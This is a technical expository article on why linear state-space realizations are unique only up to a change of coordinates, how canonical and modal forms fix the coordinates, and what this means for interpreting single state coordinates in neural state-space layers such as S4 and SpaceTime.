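# Non-uniqueness of state-space realizations and the choice of coordinates in deep state-space layers

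## What is a state-space realization, and why are its coordinates not unique?

A state-space model describes mathematically how a system changes over time in response to an outside signal. The signal is the input u, the quantity an observer can measure is the output y, and the state x is a list of n numbers that holds everything about the past that still affects the future. Control engineers began using these models in earnest around 1960, for systems such as aircraft and industrial processes. Since about 2021, machine-learning researchers have also built neural-network layers from them, including S4 and Mamba, to process long sequences such as text and audio.

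The input and output of a linear state-space model do not uniquely determine its state. If we replace the n numbers in the state with n linearly independent combinations of them and rewrite the equations to match, the model produces exactly the same output from every input. Control theorists handle this by agreeing on conventions. The ambiguity is more troublesome when interpreting a trained network. Someone may want to know what the seventh number in a layer's state represents, but an equivalent network exists in which that number is something else.

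### Input, state and output

In continuous time a linear state-space model consists of two equations,

ẋ = Ax + Bu,  y = Cx + Du,

where the dot means rate of change. The n × n matrix A determines how the state evolves by itself, B feeds the input into the state, C reads the output from the state, and D passes the input straight through to the output. In discrete time, where time advances in steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the model has the same shape:

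xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ,  yₖ = Cxₖ + Duₖ.

Neural-network layers run in discrete time, but their designers usually start from continuous equations and convert them with a chosen step size. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), who introduced S4 in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, note that converting before or after a change of state coordinates gives the same result, so the argument below holds in both continuous and discrete time.

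Two standard descriptions of such a system leave the state out altogether. One is the impulse response. Start the system at rest, apply a single unit pulse to the input, and record the output. In discrete time the record is the sequence D, CB, CAB, CA²B, …; in continuous time it is the curve h(t) = CeᴬᵗB, plus an instantaneous spike if D is not zero. Because the system is linear, its response to any other input is a sum of shifted and scaled copies of this one record. The other description is the transfer function,

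G(s) = C(sI − A)⁻¹B + D,

which is the Laplace transform of the impulse response. Its poles are the values of s at which it becomes infinite, and they set the rates at which the response decays, grows or oscillates. Expanding G(s) in powers of 1/s gives back the numbers D, CB, CAB and so on, the impulse-response coefficients. (Textbooks call them Markov parameters.)

A realization of a transfer function G(s) is any set of matrices (A, B, C, D) that produces it. The textbook chapter *Realization Theory and Algorithms* traces the word to electronics, where an engineer can go directly from the four matrices to a circuit of operational amplifiers that realizes the behaviour. A realization exists whenever G(s) is a ratio of polynomials that stays finite as s goes to infinity, and any transfer function that has one realization has infinitely many.

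### One system in two sets of coordinates

A small example makes this concrete. A leaky integrator accumulates its input and loses a fixed fraction of its contents per unit of time, like a water tank with a hole in it. Put two in series. The first leaks at rate 1 and feeds the second, the second leaks at rate 2, and the output is the content of the second:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + u,  ẋ₂ = x₁ − 2x₂,  y = x₂.

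With a semicolon between rows, the matrices are A = [−1 0; 1 −2], B = [1; 0], C = [0 1] and D = 0. The first stage multiplies the signal by 1/(s + 1) and the second by 1/(s + 2), so

G(s) = 1/((s + 1)(s + 2)),

with poles at −1 and −2. After a unit pulse the first tank holds e⁻ᵗ and the second e⁻ᵗ − e⁻²ᵗ. The output therefore climbs from zero to a peak of 0.25 at t ≈ 0.69 and then fades.

Now describe the same tanks by two other numbers, x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ and x₂′ = x₁ + 2x₂. (A prime marks new coordinates here, never a derivative.) In matrix form x′ = Tx with T = [1 1; 1 2]. Any invertible T will do, and the step from x to x′ is a similarity transformation: it turns (A, B, C) into (TAT⁻¹, TB, CT⁻¹) and leaves D alone. For this T the equations become

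ẋ₁′ = 2x₁′ − 2x₂′ + u,  ẋ₂′ = 6x₁′ − 5x₂′ + u,  y = x₂′ − x₁′.

The series of tanks is no longer visible in the equations. The input now enters both equations, each variable drives the other, and the first variable has a coefficient of +2 on itself, which alone would make it grow without limit. One second after the pulse, the old state is (0.368, 0.233) and the new state is (0.600, 0.833). The output is 0.233 in both cases, and the two outputs are equal at all other times too because x₂′ − x₁′ = x₂.

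Nothing about this T is special. The course notes *State-Space Realizations* (2008) give the general proof in one line. Substituting the new matrices into the formula for the transfer function gives

CT⁻¹(sI − TAT⁻¹)⁻¹TB = CT⁻¹ · T(sI − A)⁻¹T⁻¹ · TB = C(sI − A)⁻¹B,

and every T meets a T⁻¹ and cancels.

### Minimal realizations

Besides changing coordinates, one can get a second realization by adding states that do not affect the output. One can add any number of them, so the number of states in a realization has no upper limit, but it does have a lower one. A realization with the fewest possible states is called minimal ("irreducible" in older papers), and it only makes sense to ask about uniqueness for minimal realizations.

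A realization is minimal exactly when it is both controllable and observable. It is controllable if inputs can steer the state from any starting point to any target, and observable if the starting state can be worked out from the input and output records. The realization is controllable if the controllability matrix K = [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, and observable if the observability matrix O, formed by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹, has rank n.

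For the tanks, K = [1 −1; 0 1] and O = [0 1; 1 −2] both have rank 2, so the series realization is minimal. If the engineer had instead placed the meter on the first tank, so that y = x₁, then O would be [1 0; −1 0], which has rank 1. The second tank would still fill and drain, but it would not affect the output, and the transfer function would reduce to 1/(s + 1), which needs only one state. The second tank could then leak at rate 2 or at rate 5 without changing y. These two versions have different eigenvalues, and a similarity transformation preserves the eigenvalues of A, so no T connects them. Non-minimal realizations of the same transfer function can therefore differ by more than a change of coordinates.

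Idle states can also do harm. *Realization Theory and Algorithms* gives two-state realizations of 1/(s + 1) that have an eigenvalue of +1. The corresponding component grows exponentially if anything disturbs it, but it does not appear in G(s). In *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Kalman (1963) warned users of analog computers that electrical noise would sooner or later excite such a hidden component, and that the machine would stop working once the signal left its linear range.

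### Kalman's uniqueness theorem

The standard answer to how much an input-output record can determine comes from Rudolf Kalman's 1963 paper. In his account, inputs and outputs have concrete physical meaning, but the state is "an abstract quantity" that by definition nobody can measure directly, and it has numerical values only after someone picks a coordinate system. He then asked which of the possibly very many realizations of an observed impulse response is the system that generated it.

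Kalman's first result is that every linear system splits into four parts, according to whether the input can reach them and whether the output depends on them, and that the impulse response depends only on the part with both properties. His second result, which concerns that part, is that any two minimal realizations of the same behaviour differ only by a similarity transformation if the matrices are constant in time. Kalman saw a parallel in Edward Moore's earlier theorem that finite automata indistinguishable by experiment share one smallest version, unique up to a relabelling of its states. He left the proof of his own theorem to a companion paper. De Schutter (2000), in *Minimal state-space realization in linear system theory*, credits the result jointly to Kalman and Elmer Gilbert and adds that the transformation between two given minimal realizations is itself unique.

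The proof in *Realization Theory and Algorithms* is short, and it also shows how to compute T. Take two minimal realizations, with matrices K and O for the first and K′ and O′ for the second. Every entry of the product OK is an impulse-response coefficient of the form CAⁱB. The two systems share these coefficients, so OK = O′K′. Because O′ has full rank, one can solve this for K′ and obtain K′ = TK, with T = (O′ᵀO′)⁻¹O′ᵀO. Shifting the coefficients along by one place gives OAK = O′A′K′, from which A′ = TAT⁻¹ follows, and similar steps yield B′ = TB and C′ = CT⁻¹. Finally, K has full rank as well, so K′ = TK has only one solution:

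T = K′Kᵀ(KKᵀ)⁻¹,

which for a system with a single input reduces to T = K′K⁻¹.

The second description of the tanks has B′ = [1; 1] and A′B′ = [0; 1], so K′ = [1 0; 1 1]. Multiplying K′ on the right by K⁻¹ = [1 1; 0 1] gives [1 1; 1 2], which is the T of the example. Anyone who has only the two sets of matrices can therefore recover T.

The theorem is weaker when the matrices vary with time. Minimal realizations still differ by an invertible change of coordinates, but T may also vary with time, and Kalman pointed out that one realization of an impulse response can be stable while another is unstable. This may matter for selective layers such as Mamba, whose recurrence coefficients depend on the input and so change from step to step.

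### How large the freedom is

The matrix T has n² entries, and the only condition on them is that T be invertible. This condition excludes exceptional cases but doesn't reduce the number of free entries. Since the T between two minimal realizations is unique, different choices of T always give different realizations, so the choice of coordinates has n² degrees of freedom.

Parnichkun, Massaroli and colleagues (2024), in *State-Free Inference of State-Space Models*, reach the same figure by counting parameters in a deep-learning layer. A system with one input, one output and unrestricted matrices has n² + 2n + 1 parameters, but the 2n + 1 coefficients of its transfer function completely determine its behaviour. For the two tanks, these counts are nine and five. Amo Alonso, Sieber and Zeilinger (2024), in *State Space Models as Foundation Models*, report state sizes of 64 to 512 on a standard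 benchmark of long sequences. With 64 states and a single input and output, the system has 4,225 parameters, though 129 coefficients are enough to determine its behaviour. Parnichkun and colleagues see the surplus as a reason for caution about training the matrices directly, and they train the coefficients of the transfer function instead.

Control theorists usually remove the freedom in coordinates with a canonical form, a rule that picks exactly one realization from each class of equivalent ones. Several are in use, including the controllable, modal and balanced forms, and De Schutter remarks that different properties of a system stand out in different realizations. The choice often gets little discussion. *Identification with Orthogonal Basis Functions* (2025), a control paper about estimating systems from data, takes A to be diagonal because a similarity transformation preserves the input-output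 relation. This is legitimate for predicting outputs. For interpretation, however, *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025), which applies control theory to an older family of recurrent networks, points out that diagonal forms of this kind are "model choices rather than truths" without further structure.

### What a change of coordinates alters

To sort the quantities that depend on T from those that do not, one more pair of matrices is useful. The controllability Gramian P measures how strongly the input drives each direction of the state, and the observability Gramian Q measures how strongly each direction shows in the output:

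P = ∫ eᴬᵗBBᵀ(eᴬᵗ)ᵀ dt,  Q = ∫ (eᴬᵗ)ᵀCᵀCeᴬᵗ dt,

with both integrals running from zero to infinity, which requires a stable system. P has a statistical meaning too. If the input is white noise of unit intensity, P is the covariance matrix of the state, and its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate.

A similarity transformation T changes P to TPTᵀ and Q to (T⁻¹)ᵀQT⁻¹. The eigenvalues of P and Q also change, as *Sparsity-Assisted Signal Denoising and Pattern Recognition in Time-Series Data* (2019) notes in its summary of the theory. But the product PQ becomes T(PQ)T⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues as PQ. The square roots of these eigenvalues are the Hankel singular values.

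For the tanks, the two sets of coordinates compare as follows.

| Quantity | Series coordinates x | New coordinates x′ = Tx |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer function | 1/((s + 1)(s + 2)) | the same |
| Poles | −1, −2 | −1, −2 |
| Coefficients CB, CAB, CA²B, CA³B | 0, 1, −3, 7 | 0, 1, −3, 7 |
| Hankel singular values | 0.297, 0.047 | 0.297, 0.047 |
| Diagonal entries of A | −1, −2 | 2, −5 |
| State one second after a pulse | 0.368, 0.233 | 0.600, 0.833 |
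| Variances under white noise | 0.500, 0.083 | 0.917, 1.500 |
| Angle between the eigenvectors of A | 45° | 7.1° |

The ranking of state coordinates by variance, a natural first step in studying a network, depends on the choice of coordinates. In the series coordinates, the first has six times the variance of the second, but in the new coordinates the second has the larger variance. Rescaling alone would also reverse the order, since measuring the first tank in units ten times as large lowers its variance from 0.5 to 0.005.

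Angles also change with the coordinates. Two directions in which the system decays independently are 45 degrees apart in one description and almost coincide in the other. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescalings preserve every angle, so calling two directions in the state "similar" or "orthogonal" assumes a choice of coordinates.

Every invertible T works equally well in exact arithmetic, but on a computer some are worse than others. The condition number measures this difference. It is the factor by which a matrix can magnify relative errors, and it equals the largest stretch that the matrix applies to any direction divided by the smallest. The best possible value is 1, which rotations and reflections have. For the T used above it is about 6.9, which is harmless. For T = [1 1; 1 1.001] it is about 4,000. This matrix is a valid change of coordinates, but the two new coordinates are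 nearly equal and the output becomes y = 1000(x₂′ − x₁′). An error of 0.001 in either coordinate then shifts the output by 1, four times the peak of the tanks' impulse response. Gu and colleagues therefore conclude that one should change coordinates only with well-conditioned matrices, ideally unitary ones, which are the complex counterpart of rotations and reflections.

### State-space layers

A state-space layer is a neural-network layer whose core is a linear recurrence with a hidden state, usually made up of many small linear systems side by side. In S4, the layer receives a sequence of vectors with H entries each, and every entry has its own system with one input and one output. At each time step, a further linear map mixes the H outputs, and a nonlinear function is applied before the result passes to the next layer. S5 instead uses a single larger system with many inputs and outputs.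 The more recent Mamba-3, as *State-space models through the lens of ensemble control* (2026) describes it, combines this kind of design with complex-valued states. Most designs also include a gate, a multiplication that lets some outputs through and suppresses others. Amo Alonso and colleagues call everything around the linear recurrence its scaffolding and say that nobody understands the choice of scaffolding well.

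In these layers, the nonlinearity acts on the output y, after C is applied to the state. We can therefore apply a different T inside each of the small systems and adjust its A, B and C without changing its outputs, so the whole nonlinear network still computes the same function. In an ordinary layer of neurons, the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, so mixing two neurons before applying it changes the result. The freedom to change state coordinates also exists in the more abstract setting of *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (2026), where each layer's input may be any smooth function of the earlier layers' states. Changing coordinates in one layer then amounts to choosing a different function.

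This is the ideal case, in which A is an unrestricted matrix. Most current designs store A in diagonal form, which removes much but not all of the freedom to choose coordinates.

### Why this matters for reading a single coordinate

Suppose a researcher finds that one state coordinate of a trained layer correlates with a property of the text, such as whether a quotation is still open, and concludes that the layer stores that property in that coordinate. She tests this by setting the coordinate to zero and checking how the output changes.

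"Switching off coordinate 2" is a different intervention in each description of the two tanks. In the series description, setting the second coordinate to zero one second after the pulse empties the second tank. The output drops from 0.233 to 0, then recovers as the first tank drains into the second. In the other description, setting the second coordinate to zero at the same moment gives the state (0.600, 0), which corresponds to tank contents of 1.20 and −0.60. The output jumps to −0.600, although the pulse response of this system is never negative.

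With real tanks, one could tell which realization matches the system by looking at the physical layout, which supplies information that the input-output behaviour lacks. A trained layer's counterpart to this layout is its native coordinates, in which the computer stores and runs the layer. The question is whether these coordinates deserve as much trust as the tanks' layout.

Some claims about a state are the same whichever coordinates are chosen. If a researcher fits a linear readout w to the entire state to test whether the quotation property is present anywhere in it, the predictions are the same in all coordinates, because wx = (wT⁻¹)x′. This assumes an unpenalized fit, since a penalty on large weights makes the predictions depend on the coordinates. The poles, and so how long the system's memory lasts, are also the same in all coordinates. Claims about single coordinates, or comparisons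 of their size, depend on the choice of coordinates.

Such claims would be defensible if the layer had a privileged basis, a coordinate system that the architecture or the training singles out, so that single coordinates may carry meaning. The symmetry argument above shows that the function a layer computes need not single one out, but it leaves open whether training does. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) studied such a case in transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. In theory its coordinates should be arbitrary and no more likely to encode information than random directions, but in trained models this is false. The paper provisionally attributes the discrepancy to Adam, a training algorithm that normalizes the updates separately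 for each dimension and so treats the stored coordinates differently from mixtures of them. The abstract that Anthropic published also rules out layer normalization and the limited precision of floating-point numbers as causes.

State-space layers are also commonly trained with Adam, so the same mechanism could favour their native coordinates, even where all choices of coordinates are mathematically equivalent. But a coordinate can be statistically distinctive without representing anything a person would recognise. Evidence from a transformer's residual stream also does not automatically apply to a linear recurrence, where A already couples the coordinates from one time step to the next.

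## Does the controllable canonical form give every system one set of coordinates?

A convention can fix a coordinate system when neither the mathematics nor the training of a layer singles one out. The controllable canonical form does this by building A from the coefficients of its characteristic polynomial, det(sI − A), whose roots are the eigenvalues of A. For a controllable system with one input, this determines the coordinates completely. With several inputs, an arbitrarily small change to some systems makes the coordinates jump. If there are also several outputs, any canonical form that might replace this one has the same defect.

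### What a canonical form has to do

The word "canonical" has both a loose and a strict meaning. The University of Washington's teaching page *State-Space Realization* applies it to any standardized structure, including a diagonal A. The strict definition comes from Hazewinkel's *Moduli and Canonical Forms for Linear Dynamical Systems II* (1977). Under that definition, a canonical form is a function c that maps each realization (A, B, C) to one connected to it by a similarity transformation. The function must also give two realizations the same image exactly when a similarity transformation connects them.

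Many tidy forms lack the second property. In the series description of the two tanks, A is lower triangular, B = [1; 0] and C = [0 1]. If we swap the tanks so that the faster leak comes first, A changes from [−1 0; 1 −2] to [−2 0; 1 −1], while B and C stay the same. The transfer function also stays the same, because it is the product of 1/(s + 1) and 1/(s + 2) in either order. Both realizations fit the same pattern, so the pattern alone is not a canonical form. It would become one for this system if we also required the slower tank to come first.

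### The two tanks in controllable canonical form

Multiplying out the denominator of G(s) gives s² + 3s + 2. The controllable canonical form puts these coefficients, with their signs reversed, in the last row of A:

A = [0 1; −2 −3],  B = [0; 1],  C = [1 0].

Such a matrix is called a companion matrix. With n states, it has n − 1 ones just above the diagonal, the n coefficients in the last row, and zeros everywhere else.

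Let v be the filtered version of the input u that solves v̈ + 3v̇ + 2v = u. The two coordinates are v and v̇. The first row of A makes the second coordinate the derivative of the first, and the second row restates the differential equation. A system of order n has the coordinates v, v̇, v̈ and so on up to the (n − 1)th derivative, and C contains the coefficients of the numerator of G(s). If the numerator were s + 2, the output would be 2v + v̇.

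For the tanks, the numerator is 1, so v is the output. T = K′K⁻¹ gives T = [0 1; 1 −2], so the new coordinates are x₂, the content of the second tank, and x₁ − 2x₂, the rate at which that content changes. One second after a pulse, they are 0.233 and −0.097, so the second tank holds 0.233 and its content is falling at 0.097 per second.

In discrete time, delays take the place of derivatives. Parnichkun and colleagues start from a filtered input

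vₜ = uₜ − a₁vₜ₋₁ − … − aₙvₜ₋ₙ

and take the state to be (vₜ₋₁, …, vₜ₋ₙ), the last n values of v. The output is a weighted sum of these values, plus a direct term if D is not zero. If we hold the tanks' input constant within each second and record the output once a second, the equations become

vₜ = uₜ + 0.503vₜ₋₁ − 0.050vₜ₋₂,  yₜ = 0.200vₜ₋₁ + 0.073vₜ₋₂.

The continuous and discrete conventions use different coordinates. Converting the continuous companion form to discrete time gives a transition matrix that is no longer a companion matrix, and getting from "value and slope" to "last two values" requires a further change of coordinates.

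### Why one input leaves no freedom

In *Effectively Modeling Time Series with Simple Discrete State Spaces*, Zhang, Saab and colleagues (2023) give a short proof that every controllable system with one input has a companion form. Because the system is controllable, the columns B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B of K form a basis. Multiplying by A turns each column except the last into the next, and turns the last into AⁿB, which is a linear combination of the n columns. In this basis, A therefore has ones just below the diagonal, the coefficients of that combination in its last column, and zeros elsewhere. B becomes [1; 0; …; 0].

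The last-column form is a second companion convention, and it uses coordinates other than v and its derivatives. For the tanks it gives A = [0 −2; 1 −3], B = [1; 0] and C = [0 1]. The first coordinate is x₁ + x₂, the total content of both tanks, and the second is x₂. In discrete time, the last-column coordinates are the n inputs that would have brought the system from rest to its present state over the last n steps.

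Both conventions are canonical in the strict sense. If a change of coordinates T leaves the form's A and B unchanged, the controllability matrix K is unchanged too, so T = K′K⁻¹ is the identity. The form has 2n + 1 free numbers (n in A, n in C and one in D), the same as the number of coefficients in the transfer function.

The controllable canonical form can exist even if the system isn't observable. If the meter is on the first tank, so that y = x₁, the form has C = [2 1]. But if the input goes only into the second tank, it cannot influence the first, and no change of coordinates will produce the form.

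### Two inlets and a jump

With m inputs, K has nm columns, from which n must be chosen as a basis. A common rule is to go through the columns from left to right (first B, then AB, and so on) and keep each one that is linearly independent of those before it. The number of columns kept for each input is that input's Kronecker index, and the indices add up to n. David Luenberger's 1967 forms for systems with several inputs, and the stricter versions that followed, use structural indices of this kind to determine where the free coefficients go in A.

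The indices can change suddenly. Give the first tank a second inlet identical to the first, so that both columns of B are [1; 0]. The rule keeps b₁, skips b₂ and keeps Ab₁, which gives indices (2, 0) and the matrix [0 −2; 1 −3] from before. Now let the second inlet drip slightly into the second tank as well, so that b₂ = [1; ε]. However small ε is, b₁ and b₂ are now independent, the indices are (1, 1), and the form changes to

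A′ = [−1 − 1/ε, 1 − 1/ε; 1/ε, 1/ε − 2],  C′ = [0 ε].

For ε = 0.001 the entries of A′ are −1001, −999, 1000 and 998. The poles are still −1 and −2, and the system behaves almost exactly as it did without the drip.

*Parametrizations of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Glover and Willems, 1974) describes the same effect in general. As a system approaches the boundary between two sets of indices, some entries of A usually grow without limit, and very small entries of C cancel them. Glover and Willems also object on statistical grounds that placing a system exactly on the boundary requires estimating from noisy data that a determinant (ε in the example) is exactly zero, which is not a well-posed problem.

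### When a continuous canonical form exists

Because the tanks in this example have only one output, a better rule is to build the coordinates from that output, with T equal to the observability matrix O. Then A′ = [0 1; −2 −3] and C′ = [1 0] for every ε, and B′ = [0 ε; 1 1 − 2ε] changes smoothly as ε goes to zero.

Hazewinkel and Kalman (1976), in *On Invariants, Canonical Forms and Moduli*, asked when such a well-behaved rule exists. They proved that a continuous algebraic canonical form exists for the class of all controllable systems if and only if there is one input. They noted that one output is also enough if the systems are observable as well as controllable, and left open the case of two or more inputs and two or more outputs. A year later, Hazewinkel settled that case for real matrices and any continuous rule, algebraic or not. His conditions for systems with n states, m inputs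 and p outputs are as follows.

| Class of systems | A continuous canonical form exists exactly when |
|---|---|
| Controllable | m = 1 |
| Observable | p = 1 |
| Controllable and observable | m = 1 or p = 1 |
| Controllable and observable, eigenvalues real, distinct and nonzero | m = 1 or p = 1 |
| Controllable and observable, B and C of full rank | m = 1, p = 1, m = n or p = n |

The exception in the last row occurs when there are as many inputs as states and B is invertible. Setting T = B⁻¹ then turns B into the identity matrix and leaves no freedom in the choice of coordinates.

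A continuous canonical form always requires some restriction on the class of systems. When C = 0, shrinking a nonzero B towards zero produces equivalent systems, since rescaling the state undoes the shrinking. A canonical form must therefore send them all to the same realization. By continuity, it must also send the limit B = 0 to that realization, which is impossible because the limit isn't equivalent to the others.

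A one-state system with its pole at −1, two inputs and two outputs illustrates the main negative result. Here T is a nonzero number that multiplies B and divides C. If B = [cos θ, sin θ] and C is the same two numbers in a column, both change sign as θ goes from 0 to 180 degrees. T = −1 undoes this change, so the first and last systems are equivalent, and a canonical form must send both to the same realization. A continuous canonical form would multiply B by a nonzero factor that varies continuously with θ, so the factor could not change sign. But since B changes sign, the two realizations can agree only if the factor does too, so no continuous canonical form exists for these systems. This is the twist of a Möbius band, and Hazewinkel's proof constructs a loop of systems with the same twist for every number of states. The loop is impossible with a single input, because B would be a single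 number that had to pass through zero to change sign, and the system is not controllable when B is zero.

Canonical forms still exist for such systems. Hazewinkel and Kalman point out that there are many discontinuous ones, and that the Jordan form of a square matrix is discontinuous too. This matters when comparing systems with many inputs and outputs, such as those in S5, because any canonical form that covers all such systems gives very different coordinates to some pairs of almost identical systems. A single training run may never come near one of these discontinuities, but it isn't guaranteed to avoid them.

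### Giving up uniqueness

Glover and Willems propose dropping the requirement that each system have only one representative. They argue that several overlapping parametrizations are enough for estimating a system from data, provided that the data determine the parameters within each one and every system appears in at least one. Luenberger's type I form works this way. It allows any set of indices for which the chosen columns of K are independent, and each such set covers almost all systems. One then picks a set of columns whose determinant is far from zero. For the dripping inlet with ε = 0.001, the columns b₁ and Ab₁ have determinant 1, while b₁ and b₂ have determinant 0.001. Choosing b₁ and Ab₁ gives A′ = [0 −2; 1 −3] and B′ = [1 1.001; 0 0.001], which have no large entries.

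The theory of Hazewinkel and Kalman also uses local forms that fit together like the maps in an atlas. Systems with two states and two inputs need three maps, which use the bases (b₁, b₂), (b₁, Ab₁) and (b₂, Ab₂). Coordinates are unique within a map but change from one map to another, so any statement about "coordinate 2" has to specify the map.

Glover and Willems also consider engineers who know enough physics to write the matrices in terms of a few unknown parameters. The states then have a physical meaning, and the question is whether the transfer function determines the parameters. A parametrization is locally identifiable at a point if no other parameter values nearby give the same transfer function, and globally identifiable if no other values anywhere do. For minimal systems with q parameters, their local test checks whether a certain matrix of derivatives has rank n² + q. If it does,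 no small change of coordinates can compensate for a small change in the parameters.

Suppose the leak rates a and b of the two tanks are unknown. The transfer function fixes a + b = 3 and ab = 2, so the rates are 1 and 2, but either tank could have the faster leak. The parametrization is therefore locally identifiable at this point, but not globally. Knowing that the apparatus is a chain of two tanks removes nearly all of the freedom in T, leaving only the order of the tanks.

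### Poles and rounding errors

Even with one input, the companion form has a numerical weakness: the poles can be extremely sensitive to the coefficients. If the coefficient of sʲ changes by a small amount δ, a pole λ moves by approximately

−δλʲ / ∏(λ − λᵢ),

where the product runs over all the other poles λᵢ. Poles that are close together make the denominator small and the movement large.

The numerical analyst James Wilkinson gave the standard example, the polynomial with roots 1, 2, …, 20. With the signs of the roots reversed, it describes a chain of twenty tanks with leak rates 1 to 20. The coefficient of s¹⁹ is 210. Raising it by 2⁻²³, about 0.00000012, moves the pole at −20 to −20.85. The ten poles from −10 to −19 leave the real axis and form five oscillating pairs, one of them at −16.73 ± 2.81i. The pole at −1 hardly moves. In the formula, the multiplier of δ is about 2.4 billion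 for the pole at −16 and 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the pole at −1. Single-precision numbers near 210 are 0.000015 apart, 128 times Wilkinson's change, so that format cannot store the altered coefficient.

Sensitivity like this can make a discrete-time system unstable. The system is stable only if its poles lie inside the unit circle, and long memory requires poles close to 1. Suppose eight poles lie at 0.99, so the characteristic polynomial is (z − 0.99)⁸. Lowering the constant coefficient by 10⁻⁸ spreads the poles over a circle of radius 0.1 around 0.99. One pole moves to 1.09, and its contribution to the response grows more than 5,000-fold in a hundred steps. Here too the change is smaller than the rounding error of single precision. Storing the poles themselves avoids the problem, because an error in one stored pole moves only that pole.

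### SpaceTime

Despite this weakness, some neural-network layers use companion matrices. One example is SpaceTime, the time-series model of Zhang and colleagues, whose matrices have the last-column form. They chose this form to represent autoregressive processes, in which each value of a series is a weighted sum of the previous p values. If the coefficients in the last column are all zero and B = [1; 0; …; 0], the state is the last p inputs, and C contains the weights.

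They also prove that layers derived from continuous-time equations, such as S4, cannot represent such a process exactly. The transition matrix of a pure delay line is singular, whereas discretizing a continuous system always yields an invertible matrix. Changing coordinates does not help, because similarity preserves the zero eigenvalues. The proof does not rule out good approximations. On synthetic data, SpaceTime, S4 and its diagonal variant S4D all forecast a smooth fourth-order process accurately. Only SpaceTime recovered the true transfer function, and it forecast a sharper sixth-order process better than the other two.

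On real data, SpaceTime's gains were largest in forecasting, where it had the lowest mean squared error in 14 of 16 single-variable settings of the Informer benchmark. Its error when forecasting hourly electrical transformer temperatures 720 steps ahead was 0.076, against 0.080 for a simple linear model and 0.190 for S4. S4 classified raw speech more accurately, at 98.3% to SpaceTime's 97.3%. A companion matrix is a shift matrix plus a rank-one matrix, and an algorithm that exploits this halved SpaceTime's training time, to 66 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 49 for S4 and 240 for a transformer network. *Chimera* (2024), a later time-series model, uses companion matrices for the same computational reason.

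SpaceTime's layer is not in canonical form, however, because it trains B as well as A and C. Any invertible polynomial in A commutes with A, so using it as T changes only B and C. For the tanks in last-column form, T = A + 3I turns B = [1; 0] into [3; 1] and C = [0 1] into [−0.5 1.5] without changing A or the output. The choice of coordinates for a system with n states therefore keeps n of its original n² degrees of freedom. A trained SpaceTime state is a list of recent inputs only if B and the last column end up in the special arrangement described above.

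To keep gradients bounded, SpaceTime also rescales the coefficients so that their absolute values add up to 1. This keeps every pole within the unit circle, but it excludes many stable systems. For example, a system with two poles at 0.9 is stable, but its polynomial is z² − 1.8z + 0.81, and the absolute values 1.8 and 0.81 add up to 2.61. Under this constraint, two equal positive poles can't exceed 0.414, so their response almost vanishes after ten steps.

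### The rational transfer function layer

Parnichkun and colleagues use the true companion form, with B fixed at [1; 0; …; 0]. Their layer, RTF, stores only the coefficients of the transfer function and does not compute the state during training. It pads the numerator and denominator coefficients with zeros to the sequence length, takes the fast Fourier transform of each, and divides the first result by the second. An inverse transform then gives the impulse response. The amount of computation depends on the sequence length and not on the number of states. The trained layer computes the state only when it runs one step at a time, and each step takes one shift and two dot products.

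On the Long Range Arena, a benchmark of six classification tasks with long sequences, RTF averaged 87.7%, compared with 86.7% for both S4 and S4D and 87.5% for S5. It trained 35% faster than S4 on average. On the hardest task, Path-X, RTF did no better than guessing with 64 states and needed 2,048. Larger states also helped RTF copy 1,024 symbols from memory. It reached 100% accuracy with 256 states, while S4 stayed below 36% at every size. With 64 states, S4 scored 29% and RTF 22%.

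SpaceTime, which Parnichkun and colleagues ran with the same settings as RTF, averaged 70.3% because it failed to learn two of the six tasks. The two layers also differ in their constraints and starting values, so this doesn't show that a strictly canonical form trains better. Parnichkun and colleagues blame the constraint on SpaceTime's coefficients. Removing it in their own layer raised accuracy on the image task from 89.2% to 90.0%. When they compressed the long filters of an existing language model into small state-space systems, the diagonal version had the lower error with 16 and 64 states, although the companion form can represent more systems. The companion form was better only with 4 states.

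RTF leaves the coefficients unconstrained and starts training with all the denominator coefficients at zero, as far as possible from the limit of SpaceTime's constraint. All the poles then lie at zero, and the state is a list of recent inputs. In a layer with 64 states, changing the last coefficient from 0 to 0.000001 moves all 64 poles to a circle of radius 0.81. The output barely changes, because the impulse response gains only an echo 64 steps later that is a million times weaker than the original. When poles cluster like this, the impulse response is a better guide to what the layer does than the pole positions are.

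### What a companion coordinate can tell an interpreter

The companion form answers the objection that single coordinates are arbitrary, because equivalent realizations of a controllable one-input system have identical coordinates in this form. Each coordinate has an exact description, but that description is the same for every system. In discrete time, coordinate 7 is always the value that coordinate 1 had six steps earlier, whatever the layer has learned. The layer's learning is in the coefficients, which determine how it filters the input and weights the stored values.

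The researcher who finds a coordinate that tracks whether a quotation is open might be studying a companion layer. There, the value in coordinate 1 moves to coordinate 2 at the next step and to coordinate 3 at the step after that. If the filtered signal v indicates an open quotation for as long as the quotation lasts, all the coordinates soon carry the same information. Setting coordinate 7 to zero erases one past value of v, and the zero then moves to coordinate 8, and so on. Ranking the coordinates by variance doesn't help either, because they are delayed copies of one signal and all have the same variance under white noise.

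The coefficients are also hard to interpret individually, since each pole depends on all of them. Changing the tanks' coefficient from 3 to 3.01 moves the poles from −1 and −2 to −0.990 and −2.020, so no coefficient describes only the slow decay or only the fast one. A must be diagonal for each decay to have its own coordinate.

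## What do modal coordinates mean, and how close to unique are they?

Partial fractions give each decay its own coordinate. If the n poles λ₁, …, λₙ of a transfer function are all different, then

G(s) = D + r₁/(s − λ₁) + … + rₙ/(s − λₙ).

To find the weight rᵢ, known as the residue, multiply G(s) by s − λᵢ and then set s = λᵢ. For the two tanks this gives 1 at the pole −1 and −1 at the pole −2, so

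1/((s + 1)(s + 2)) = 1/(s + 1) − 1/(s + 2).

Each fraction is the transfer function of one leaky integrator. The chain of tanks therefore behaves exactly like two separate tanks that receive the same inflow, with a meter that shows the difference between their contents:

ż₁ = −z₁ + u,  ż₂ = −2z₂ + u,  y = z₁ − z₂.

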